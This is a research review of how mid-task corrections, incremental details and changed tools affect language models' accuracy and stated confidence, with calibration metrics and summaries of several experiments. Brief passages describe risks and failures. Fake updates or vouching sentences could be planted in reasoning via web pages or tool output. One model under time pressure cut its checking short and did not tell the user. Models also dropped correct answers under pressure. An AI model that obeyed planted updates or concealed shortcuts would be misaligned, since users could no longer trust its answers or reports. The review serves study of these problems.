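# How changes of context during a task affect language models' calibration and stated assumptions

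## What can change during a task, and what calibrated confidence means

A language model's context is everything it receives as input at a given moment: the instructions, the conversation, tool results, and its own earlier text. On a long task, part of that context can go out of date. A context shift is a change during a task in what the user wants, in the information the model receives, or in the tools and records it works with. After such a shift, the model may keep relying on what was true before, and it may also keep reporting the confidence it had then. Detecting misplaced confidence requires recording both the model's confidence and whether its answers are right, and few experiments do both.

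A user asks a model for a program that adds up sales by month from a file with comma-separated columns and day-first dates. Halfway through, after the model has written the code that reads the file, the user says that the file actually uses semicolons and puts the month first. If the model keeps the commas, the program will probably crash on the first line, and the mistake will be obvious. If it keeps the day-first dates, the program will count a sale dated 03/04 in April instead of March, without showing an error. The day-first assumption was sound when the model made it, but the correction made it stale. If the model then says "I am 90% sure this works", the user can't tell whether that figure applies to the corrected file or is left over from the old one, unless the model also says what the figure depends on ("if dates put the day first").

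### Five kinds of change

The coding case is an explicit correction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of change by giving a model a query *q*, letting it reason up to some point, and then sending an update *u*. An update counts as necessary when the right answer to *q* alone differs from the right answer to *q* and *u* together. For programming problems, the updates alter starter code, adjust the ranges of variables, or add constraints and sample test cases. By this definition an answer that ignores the update is wrong, so confidence in anything carried over from before should fall, in most cases to near zero. Confidence in the revised answer should be what it would have been had the request been right from the start, minus whatever accuracy the model loses by taking in the correction imperfectly. The paper measures accuracy and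 answer length, but not confidence.

Details can also arrive over several turns without correcting earlier ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, studied this with guessing games, recording both accuracy and confidence. The model learns that a city is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that its climate is tropical, and names its best guess each time. Confidence should rise because every hint removes candidates. It should stay the same after a turn that adds nothing, which they tested by replacing a real hint with a placebo exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). Confidence should rise only while information accumulates. If the user changes the goal, for example from a hotel in Lyon to one in Marseille, confidence that the old answer still fits should fall, as it should after a correction.

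A silent change is one that nobody announces and that produces no error message. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies how such changes affect agents, which are language models that act in several steps through tools. An agent gains experience with a tool, the tool changes, and the agent then faces a final task. One version of the documentation gives the range of a value but not its meaning. As a hypothetical example, a priority field could keep its range of 1 to 5 while 1 changes from most urgent to least urgent. With this kind of documentation, agents whose experience dated from before the change succeeded far less often than agents with no experience. This result concerns success rates, not stated confidence.

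After a silent change, an agent's confidence should ideally fall on exactly the tasks that changed, but the agent may have no sign of which those are. It can still be calibrated on average if it slightly lowers its confidence in everything it remembers, based on how often tools change, and removes that reduction once it has checked. When the new tool definition does show the change, confidence in the old call should fall at once. The agents in *Experience Rot* copied their earlier call in that situation too.

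When a user objects without bringing new evidence, the model's confidence in its original answer should stay the same. If the model gives way anyway, its confidence in the replacement should be low. An objection from someone who knows the subject is itself a little evidence, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, drew their messages at random from a set of persuasive strategies, so objections in their experiment gave the model very little evidence. They measured accuracy and confidence for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three sets of factual questions. Far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On average, a correct answer had become incorrect in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence went up.

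Finally, an agent can change direction by itself. The text from the abandoned attempt stays in the context, along with whatever confidence the agent attached to it, though this is not strictly a context shift because nothing outside the agent has changed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call these changes of direction path switching. They found at least one switch in 86.8% of trajectories (the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task) on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require persistent web searching. Their detector looks for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and misses about a quarter of the switches that human annotators marked, so the true share may be higher.

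In one of their trajectories, the agent has to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searches first for headmasters who became ambassadors and states 70% confidence, then 65%. It switches to the Nobel Prize clue at 60% and combines the clues at 55%. That search leads to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rises through 85% and 90% to 95%. The early 70% was a judgement about a line of search that the agent later dropped, so it should no longer apply after the switch. Whether the next figure should be higher or lower depends entirely on what the new search finds.

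### Calibration and ranking

In each of these cases, "ought to" means the same thing: confidence should match the share of answers that are right. Formally, a model is calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c.

In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. No finite sample allows anyone to check this for every possible c, so the usual practice is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

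ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Each bin's gap is weighted by its share of the answers. A perfect ECE is 0. If a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

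ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that choices like this can change which method scores better. Comparing ECE values across papers is therefore risky.

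Both older works are mainly historical background. Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that rescaling their outputs with a single fitted parameter corrected this surprisingly well. Kadavath and colleagues later found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Neither group changed a question while the model was answering it.

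Many of the experiments on agents report AUROC instead of ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it overstates its reliability by almost 50 percentage points. A model that always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence. AUROC is therefore the right measure for deciding which answers to check first, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a single answer marked "80%".

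### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers obtain a confidence in four main ways, and the ways do not always agree.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, usually between 0 and 100. This is called verbalised confidence. It needs no access to the model's internals, and an agent can give a number at every step, as in the headmaster example.

Another way uses the probabilities from which the model generates text. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Zhang, Li and colleagues take the average of the log-probabilities over the answer and exponentiate it:

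c = exp( (1/|r|) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

where |r| is the number of tokens in the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give about 0.71. A weakness is that this measures the wording as well as the content. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and they can get different scores.

A researcher can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question many times, say twenty, and taking the share of samples that agree with the answer. This method is called self-consistency. It can mislead after a context shift because all the samples start from the same context. If that context contains a stale assumption, all twenty samples can agree on the same outdated answer.

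The remaining way is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability it gives to "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, before it has proposed one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added P(Sufficient), the probability the model gives that the information so far is enough to make its answer the only correct one. This measure suits tasks where details arrive over several turns, because a guess made after one hint may be correct without enough information to support it. In their city-guessing game, P(True) for the largest Qwen model they tested rose by 14.61 points after a placebo turn that contained no information, while P(Sufficient) fell by 11.80 points.

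The method used to measure confidence can matter as much as the choice of model. On the same trivia questions, before anybody applied pressure, Zhang, Li and colleagues found an ECE of 6.4% for Llama 3.1 8B with token probabilities, 19.8% with self-consistency, 22.0% with verbalised confidence and 22.9% with P(True). In Li and colleagues' experiments on search agents, however, verbalised confidence did better than token probabilities, separating finished successes from failures with a mean AUROC of 0.85. These results are compatible because they concern different models and tasks, and the first is about calibration while the second is about ranking.

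### Why the changed tasks need a score of their own

Suppose a model does 100 tasks and states 80% confidence on each one, and something changes partway through 20 of them.

| Tasks | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 72 | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Changed | 20 | 8 | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

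All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. The eighty tasks where confidence is 10 points too low cancel out the twenty where it is 40 points too high. A user whose task changed would be relying on a confidence figure twice as high as it should be.

Other overall scores help only a little. AUROC is 0.5 here because the model's confidence doesn't separate successes from failures, but it would be 0.5 for any model that always said 80%, with or without changed tasks. If the model had instead stated 90% on the unchanged tasks and 40% on the changed ones, the ECE would still be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.75 and the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, would improve from 0.16 to 0.12. The Brier score therefore penalizes the uniform 80%, but you can't tell from a score of 0.16 that the changed tasks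 are the cause.

Cancellation of this kind occurs in real language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for it in 48 pairs of models and benchmarks, using twelve models and four benchmarks. In 18 pairs, calibration error in the worst region of the data exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held on average 41% of the test examples. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and nothing in their questions changed part-way. The finding therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how often context shifts produce the same pattern. In work closer to the subject of this report, Lin and colleagues followed agents for up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

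Statisticians have a stricter requirement for such cases, multicalibration, which demands calibration within each of several groups, even when the groups overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, motivate it with a model that is too sure about academic citations and not sure enough about the capitals of US states, and is nevertheless perfectly calibrated overall. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example of a group in which a user would want the guarantee to hold. The groups can just as well be changed and unchanged tasks, or the separate turns of a conversation. For changed tasks the condition becomes

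P(correct | confidence = c, task changed) = c.

Calibration after a context shift must therefore be measured separately on the changed cases. This is easy for an experimenter, who made the changes and knows where they are. But a user who isn't told about a change doesn't know which cases it affects, so they can't simply lower the stated confidence to correct for it. Small groups also give noisy estimates. With 8 successes in 20 changed tasks, the standard error of the accuracy is about 11 percentage points, so a 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy is convincing, but a 10-point gap would not be.

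AUROC measures how well a model's confidence ranks successes above failures, but when pooled across tasks it can be high merely because the model states lower confidence on harder tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) removes that effect by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Tasks that include a change may also be harder even without it, which is a reason to run each one again with the change left out.

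## Corrections that arrive while the model is reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which can take several minutes on a hard programming problem. If the user notices a mistake in the request during that time and corrects it, the model has to fit the correction into working already based on the mistake. Wu and colleagues tested how well models do this.

### The experiment

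Wu and colleagues altered ordinary benchmark problems so that a correction would turn each one back into the original. One altered problem asks for the least possible perimeter of an isosceles triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22, with a third side of 2. The correction shortens the equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third side and asks for the greatest perimeter, which makes the answer 31. GPT-5 drafted the altered problems and the corrections, and the researchers checked every one and rewrote those that didn't work. They report 1,401 problems in the published set.

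Each run then has four steps:

1. The model reasons about the altered problem *q* from beginning to end, so that the experimenters know how long its full reasoning is.
2. They cut that reasoning off at a fraction X of its length, with X running from 0.1 to 0.9.
3. They insert the update *u* between two marker tags, inside the reasoning itself, and the model continues from there to a new answer a′. Its standing instructions have already told it that the user may send updates in this format and that it should use them.
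4. They score a′ against the right answer to the updated problem, a*(q, u).

The result is an accuracy for each cutting point:

A(X) = P(a′ = a*(q, u) | cut at X)

Together, *q* and *u* make up the original benchmark problem, so the model's ordinary score on that benchmark shows how it would have done had the request been right from the start. However, a model might have memorised the original answer and could give it without using the update. To rule this out, the researchers gave the models the altered problems without the update and marked the results against the original answers. The models scored close to zero.

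The problems came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), AIME (a competition for strong high-school students) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The three main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. All three are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The experiment needs such models because the experimenter has to stop the model while it is reasoning and edit what it has written.

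### How much accuracy falls, and why

Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and late updates reduced it most. When an update arrives 90% of the way through the reasoning (X = 0.9), nearly all the working in the context concerns the wrong problem, and the model is about to finish. Grouping runs by the absolute length of the reasoning instead of the fraction showed the same pattern.

Some of the loss on programming problems may have little to do with reasoning. In one case, the starter code gives a method the wrong name and the update supplies the right one. An otherwise correct solution that keeps the old name still fails, because the grading program can't call it.

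Wu and colleagues attribute the other errors to what they call self-doubt. Their main example is a programming problem about a music contest in which the jury gives each band a score from 0 to y. The update corrects the range to 1 to y, which leaves y possible scores instead of y + 1. With three bands and y = 10, there are then 1,000 combinations of scores instead of 1,331. After the update, the model rereads the problem, notes that the two ranges conflict, and goes back and forth between them. It even works out that the new range has y values. In runs like this one, the model treats the conflict as evidence against the update and continues with the original problem. The name "self-doubt" is slightly confusing, because the model doubts the user's correction. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses the same term for nearly the opposite failure, in which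 a model abandons a right answer because someone questions it.

When the update came 30% of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80% of the errors that followed involved self-doubt. GPT-5 labelled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. The rate of self-doubt varied a lot between models, with very little in GPT-OSS, and was higher in mathematics than in programming.

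The 80% figure also doesn't show that doubt causes the errors, because GPT-5 labelled only failed runs. If the model hesitates just as often in successful runs, hesitation doesn't explain the failures. Stronger evidence comes from changing how the update arrives and seeing whether the errors go away.

### A sentence that vouches for the update

The researchers did this by adding text in the model's own voice to the reasoning. Before the update, they added a sentence noting that an update has come from the user. After it, they added "I have verified that the update is provided by the user," followed by a statement that the reasoning needs to change accordingly and an introduction to the changed reasoning.

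On GSM8K and MATH-500, this eliminated the loss for the main models. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, it only reduced the loss, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile on programming. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording.

It's less clear which part of the text makes the remedy effective. The inserted passage contains an assurance that the update can be trusted, an instruction to revise the reasoning, and the start of that revision. The paraphrase similarly confirms the source and commits the model to using the new information. Testing a version with only the instruction to revise would show whether the reassurance matters. Without that comparison, self-doubt could explain why the remedy works, but so could a simpler account in which the model tends to continue its current line of thought and the added text starts a new one.

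Larger models handle updates better, up to a point. Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its original accuracy after updates, even on the easier problems, whereas the 8B and 32B versions lost accuracy only on AIME. An 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 stayed below its normal score even with the added text. GPT-OSS-120B depended less on that text than GPT-OSS-20B did.

Instead of continuing, the model can discard its reasoning and start again with the corrected request. The later the correction comes, the more reasoning this wastes. If a full solution takes 100 units of reasoning, restarting at X = 0.9 brings the total to 190, counting the 90 already used. With the added text, GPT-OSS on programming problems never used more than about 110, and its accuracy hardly depended on when the update came. For the other models, continuing also usually took less reasoning than restarting, but it was not always as accurate.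 Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench and Qwen on GSM8K reached around 95% of the accuracy they have when given the right problem from the start. A restart should recover the remaining 5%, since nothing from the old problem stays in the context. Whether that is worth up to 80 extra units of reasoning depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user.

### When it is reasonable to doubt a correction

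All the updates in this experiment are genuine, so doubting them can only do harm. Outside the experiment, text that appears during a model's reasoning and is presented as the user's could also be a software fault or an instruction someone planted in a web page or a tool's output.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied the reverse case. They started from reasoning that led to a right answer and spoiled one step of it, for instance by adding a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. Then they let the model continue eight times and counted how often it still reached the right answer. The nine open-weight models recovered in most cases, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" played a central part in the recovery. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in a way that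 removed most of these phrases, accuracy fell.

So a model that stops to question inserted text does well in one experiment and badly in the other, and the only difference is whether the text was correct. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, while late updates did more harm than early ones in Wu and colleagues'. A likely reason is that when the inserted text is wrong, a model can fall back on its earlier work, so having more of it helps, but when the text is right, the model has to give that work up.

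Suppose a model can't tell whether a correction is genuine. If the probability that it is genuine is *p*, and the model would solve either version of the problem 90% of the time, its confidence in an answer to the corrected version should be 0.9*p*. When *p* is 0.7, that is 63%, compared with 27% for an answer to the original version. The model should therefore adopt the correction, but with less confidence than usual, and ideally say that its answer depends on the correction being real.

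The sentence used to vouch for the update raises *p* without providing evidence. The model has not verified the update, and anyone who can insert a false update can insert the same sentence after it. The sentence is fine for diagnosis, because the experimenters know the update is real. A product that added it automatically would first need to check the update's source outside the model.

A safer way to establish the source is to deliver the correction where user messages normally go. Wu and colleagues tried closing the reasoning and adding a new user message. This worked better than the bare tags but slightly worse than the tags with the added text, though Qwen3 and Magistral often produced badly formatted output after such a message, which complicates the comparison. In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) found a way to add text to several parts of the context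 while the model continues to write. They split MATH-500 problems in two, with the second part supplying missing information or correcting an error, and inserted that part into the prompt, the reasoning and the reply at the same time. When the second part came early, accuracy was close to what the models achieved with the whole problem from the start. Accuracy dropped as the second part came later. They didn't train the models for this, so at least some of the difficulty with corrections seems to come from how the software delivers them.

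### Interruptions that only ask for speed

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models without changing the problem. When they ended the reasoning early and demanded an answer, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than normal. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning appeared in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found signs of it in newer open models, in nearly half of the early stops for Qwen3.5-4B and about a fifth for Gemma 4 E4B.

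A request to hurry could instead cause what the paper calls panic, where the model stops reasoning almost immediately and answers badly. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of AIME runs when the request came at X = 0.3, and in under 5% at X = 0.9.

In one of these runs, the model was solving a lottery problem and had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. After the request to hurry, it wrote a neat solution with numbered steps, but it divided 1/210 by 115/210 and got 1/105 instead of 1/115. The model didn't tell the user that it had cut its checking short.

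### Other models and settings

Companies generally don't let outsiders edit the reasoning of proprietary models, so Wu and colleagues could test one only indirectly. They switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it reason in its visible reply, where they could interrupt it. All three failures appeared, but the model performs far worse than normal in this mode, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a test of its internal reasoning.

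Proprietary models are easier to test between actions than while they are reasoning. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents an incomplete or mistaken request, then sent the missing or corrected information about 60% of the way through the task. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of 165 tasks, compared with 22 when the message never came. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63, compared with 14. When the message corrected an error, most models had a success rate close to zero without it, and Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions of receiving it. The agents clearly used late corrections, but because the comparison runs never received the message, the results show how much the agents gained from it, not how much they lost by getting it late.

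Handling corrections looks harder in spoken conversation. *EchoChain* (2026) tested voice models that listen while they talk, interrupting them in 200 conversations, and no model passed more than half of them. A control condition in which speaker and model took turns suggests that the interruptions themselves caused a substantial share of the failures.

Users of coding assistants can already send a correction while a request is running. As Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, the companies don't disclose how this works. If an assistant holds the message until the model finishes a step and then adds it as a normal user message, this is closer to Zou and colleagues' experiment than to an update that arrives while the model is reasoning. The 60% loss is therefore a poor guide to how often these products ignore a correction.

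Wu and colleagues suggest that future work simulate interruptions during training, rewarding right answers and penalising leakage, panic and self-doubt. If every simulated update is genuine, the penalty for self-doubt could teach the model to believe anything that looks like an update. Training would therefore have to include some false updates that the model should reject.

### What the losses imply for confidence

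Wu and colleagues write in their impact statement that interrupted models sometimes give wrong or misleading outputs "with high confidence", but this is their impression, since they didn't measure confidence.

The accuracy losses don't show whether the models remain calibrated. A model that is right less often after an update is still calibrated if it lowers its stated confidence to match, and overconfident if it doesn't. Self-doubt could lead to either outcome. A model that has spent a page reasoning about which score range applies has good reason to report low confidence, but it may also settle on the old range and give its answer without mentioning any doubt about the range.

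A model may also be well calibrated about the original problem rather than the corrected one, and a single confidence figure would hide this. The correction always changes the right answer, so no answer to a mathematics problem can be right for both versions. If a model ignores the correction and its answer has a 90% chance of being right for the original problem, that answer has at most a 10% chance of being right for the corrected one. A stated confidence of 90% would then be accurate for the original problem but at least 80 points too high for the corrected one. Marking each answer against both versions would separate these outdated answers from ordinary mistakes.

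Reasoning can make a model's confidence less reliable even without an interruption, which gives some reason to expect poor calibration when a correction arrives. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. Solving it often improved calibration, but on logic problems Claude's expected calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models on questions designed to mislead, but stresses that its evidence is limited. The problems didn't change during the reasoning in either study, so neither shows how a correction affects confidence.

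Existing methods could test how a correction that arrives during reasoning affects a model's confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state, before reasoning, how likely they are to solve the problem and, after reasoning, how confident they are in their answer. Wu and colleagues' procedure could measure confidence just before the update, just after it and at the final answer. A model that takes in the correction should lose confidence in its old result at the second measurement, and regain confidence by the third only if it has reworked the problem. Repeating the runs with false updates would show whether the model's confidence depends on the evidence for a correction or just on being told there is one.

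## Early assumptions and changed goals in conversation

Many requests are incomplete, and the user supplies the missing details later in the conversation. A model can ask for those details, wait for them, or make an assumption and answer at once. If it answers early, that answer stays in the context, and when the missing details arrive, the model often revises it instead of starting again.

In one school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and two melt every 15 minutes, so it takes him five hours to have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers earlier has to assume that no snowballs melt, and it gets three hours. That assumption is reasonable until the user mentions the melting. The user doesn't say that the earlier answer is wrong, so the model has to infer this from the new detail.

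### Splitting an instruction into pieces

The snowball problem comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first circulated in 2025), in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues report the main experiment on this behaviour. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and had a language model split each one into pieces, worded as a user might say them in a chat. The first piece gives the overall aim, and each remaining piece adds one detail that makes sense in any order. As a check, they joined the pieces into one message and discarded any instruction on which models scored below 80% of their score on the original. They also reviewed every split instruction by hand.

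GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It is given the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fits the assistant's last message. If the assistant asks about melting, for example, it gets the piece about melting. The assistant isn't told that more details are coming. The software scores each answer the assistant attempts, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best attempt counts, so the assistant can have several chances, compared with one when it gets the complete instruction at the start.

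The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, solutions to school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of several documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

On average, models scored 39% lower in relative terms when the instruction arrived in pieces, so a model that scores 90 on complete instructions would drop to about 55. Every model scored lower on every task, but the size of the drop varied. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries but only from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. The rewording explains little of this, because models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score. The pieces also don't have to be very small, since cutting an instruction in two caused a large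 drop in a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

How much performance drops when a model receives a task in pieces depends on the task. Translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time caused no clear loss, since a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an old one. Some information-seeking tasks also show no loss. The loss occurs when the pieces affect the same answer, as in the snowball problem, where the melting changes the number of snowballs.

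### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues then asked whether models had become worse at the tasks or only less consistent. For the ten scores S that a model gets on one instruction, each between 0 and 100, they define

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

and average both over the instructions. Aptitude is roughly what a model achieves in its best runs, and unreliability is the distance between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same split instruction were 50 points apart on average.

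The contrast between aptitude and unreliability comes partly from how they are defined. On four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 100 or 0. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the instruction in only five runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Almost any drop from always solving an instruction to sometimes solving it therefore counts as unreliability. The figures do show that models can usually still solve an instruction after it is split, but whether they do depends on how the conversation goes.

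Calibration is harder when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same instruction, although the experiment didn't measure confidence. The difficulty of the task can't show whether a particular run will succeed, so a useful confidence estimate would have to reflect the conversation itself, for instance whether the model has already committed to an answer. Self-consistency, which compares several sampled answers, would probably reveal the problem only if each sample came from a separate conversation.

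Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't help much. With it at zero for both assistant and simulated user, GPT-4o still had an unreliability of about 30 points on split instructions, compared with about 3 on complete ones. Models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

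### What happens after an early answer

Sorting the conversations by when the model first attempted an answer gave a clear pattern on the code and maths tasks:

| First attempt, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| 80–100% | 64.4 |

On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered in the first turn, so the timing varied too little to compare.

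Laban and colleagues conclude that early answers introduce wrong assumptions that later conflict with what the user says. This is plausible, but the table alone doesn't establish it. Models may answer early on the same problems they would misjudge anyway. The scoring could also exaggerate the pattern. Because a correct answer ends the conversation, a correct first attempt always comes in the last turn that takes place. If the groups are based only on turns that took place, every correct first attempt falls in the bottom row, and the upper rows contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong.

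The length of the answers is better evidence that models build on what they wrote before. On code, database and summary tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to a complete instruction, and each later attempt was longer. Even correct final answers were longer when the instructions were split, with programs averaging 850 characters instead of 668 and database queries 14% longer. A model that rewrote its program from scratch once it had all the details would have little reason to write more code.

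Details from the middle of a conversation had the least influence. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

Scores fell about as much for the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the other models, and their replies were a third longer on average. Longer replies tended to score lower on five of the six tasks, possibly because they contain more assumptions.

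### Repeating the details

If models lose accuracy only because they forget details, repeating those details should restore it. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on code, database queries, tool calls and maths. In the recap version, the user ends by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listing every detail and asking it to try again. In the snowball version, every user message repeats all the earlier details along with the new one.

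| How the details arrive | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. Repetition at every turn recovered 18% of it for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Repetition is more practical for an automatic system, because the recap requires identifying the last message in advance. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt that details might be missing, and that it could ask for them, raised its average by about one point.

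In the recap version, the last message contains everything in the one-message version, and the model gets it as an extra chance after its earlier attempts. If the earlier conversation did no harm, GPT-4o should therefore have scored at least 90.9, but it scored 76.6. The 14-point gap must come from the rest of the context, which is mostly the model's own earlier answers, though being told that those answers were wrong may also have had some effect. Laban and colleagues accordingly advise users who are stuck to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation with it.

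### Is the model misreading the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain the same losses differently. They consider early guessing reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and tends to penalise evasive replies. In their view, the losses occur later, when the model misreads the user's next message. Suppose the model answers "three hours" and the user replies only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The user means that the answer was wrong, but the model may take the lack of complaint as approval and treat the melting as a minor addition.

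They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

with the sum running over every intention I that the user might have. P(R | I) is the ability to carry out a request once it is clear, and P(I | C) is the ability to work out what the request is. Liu and colleagues argue that only the latter suffers in a long conversation. They add that larger models won't solve this, because a larger model just gets better at guessing what an average user would want.

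To test this, they put another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation, rewrites it as one complete request, and passes only that request on. It follows a short list of guidelines that a separate model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions, using five examples per task. They ran the test on the four tasks where answers are either right or wrong, and averaged the results over five runs.

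| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, the table gives the mean of the four task scores. The paper prints 92.7, which doesn't match them.)

These runs also repeat the original experiment on newer models. GPT-5.2 still lost 47% of its score, and DeepSeek's reasoning model still lost 36%. The pieces came in a logical order this time, so a jumbled order did not cause these losses. Companies have since released stronger models, and their losses may differ.

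The mediator changes two things at once, so its gain of 20 points or more doesn't settle the disagreement. It spells out what the user wants, and it removes the assistant's old answers from the context. One of its guidelines is to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses, which would also help if old answers were the problem. Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini reached only 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a memory system that retrieves stored facts, so simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Reliance on old answers is still possible, since a summary can carry a wrong assumption forward as if the user had stated it.

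The earlier experiment partly separates the two accounts. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 when it received the user's pieces in one message without a mediator, well above the 73.9 it reached with a mediator. The pieces evidently contain the necessary information, and a model that sees them fresh has little trouble understanding them. The recap makes the request explicit and leaves no room to mistake silence for approval, but it keeps the old answers in the context, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 66.5 with it. Both comparisons suggest that the old answers account for more of the loss. They aren't conclusive, partly because the scores come from different experiments, and partly because putting the pieces in a single message also makes it obvious that they all belong to one request.

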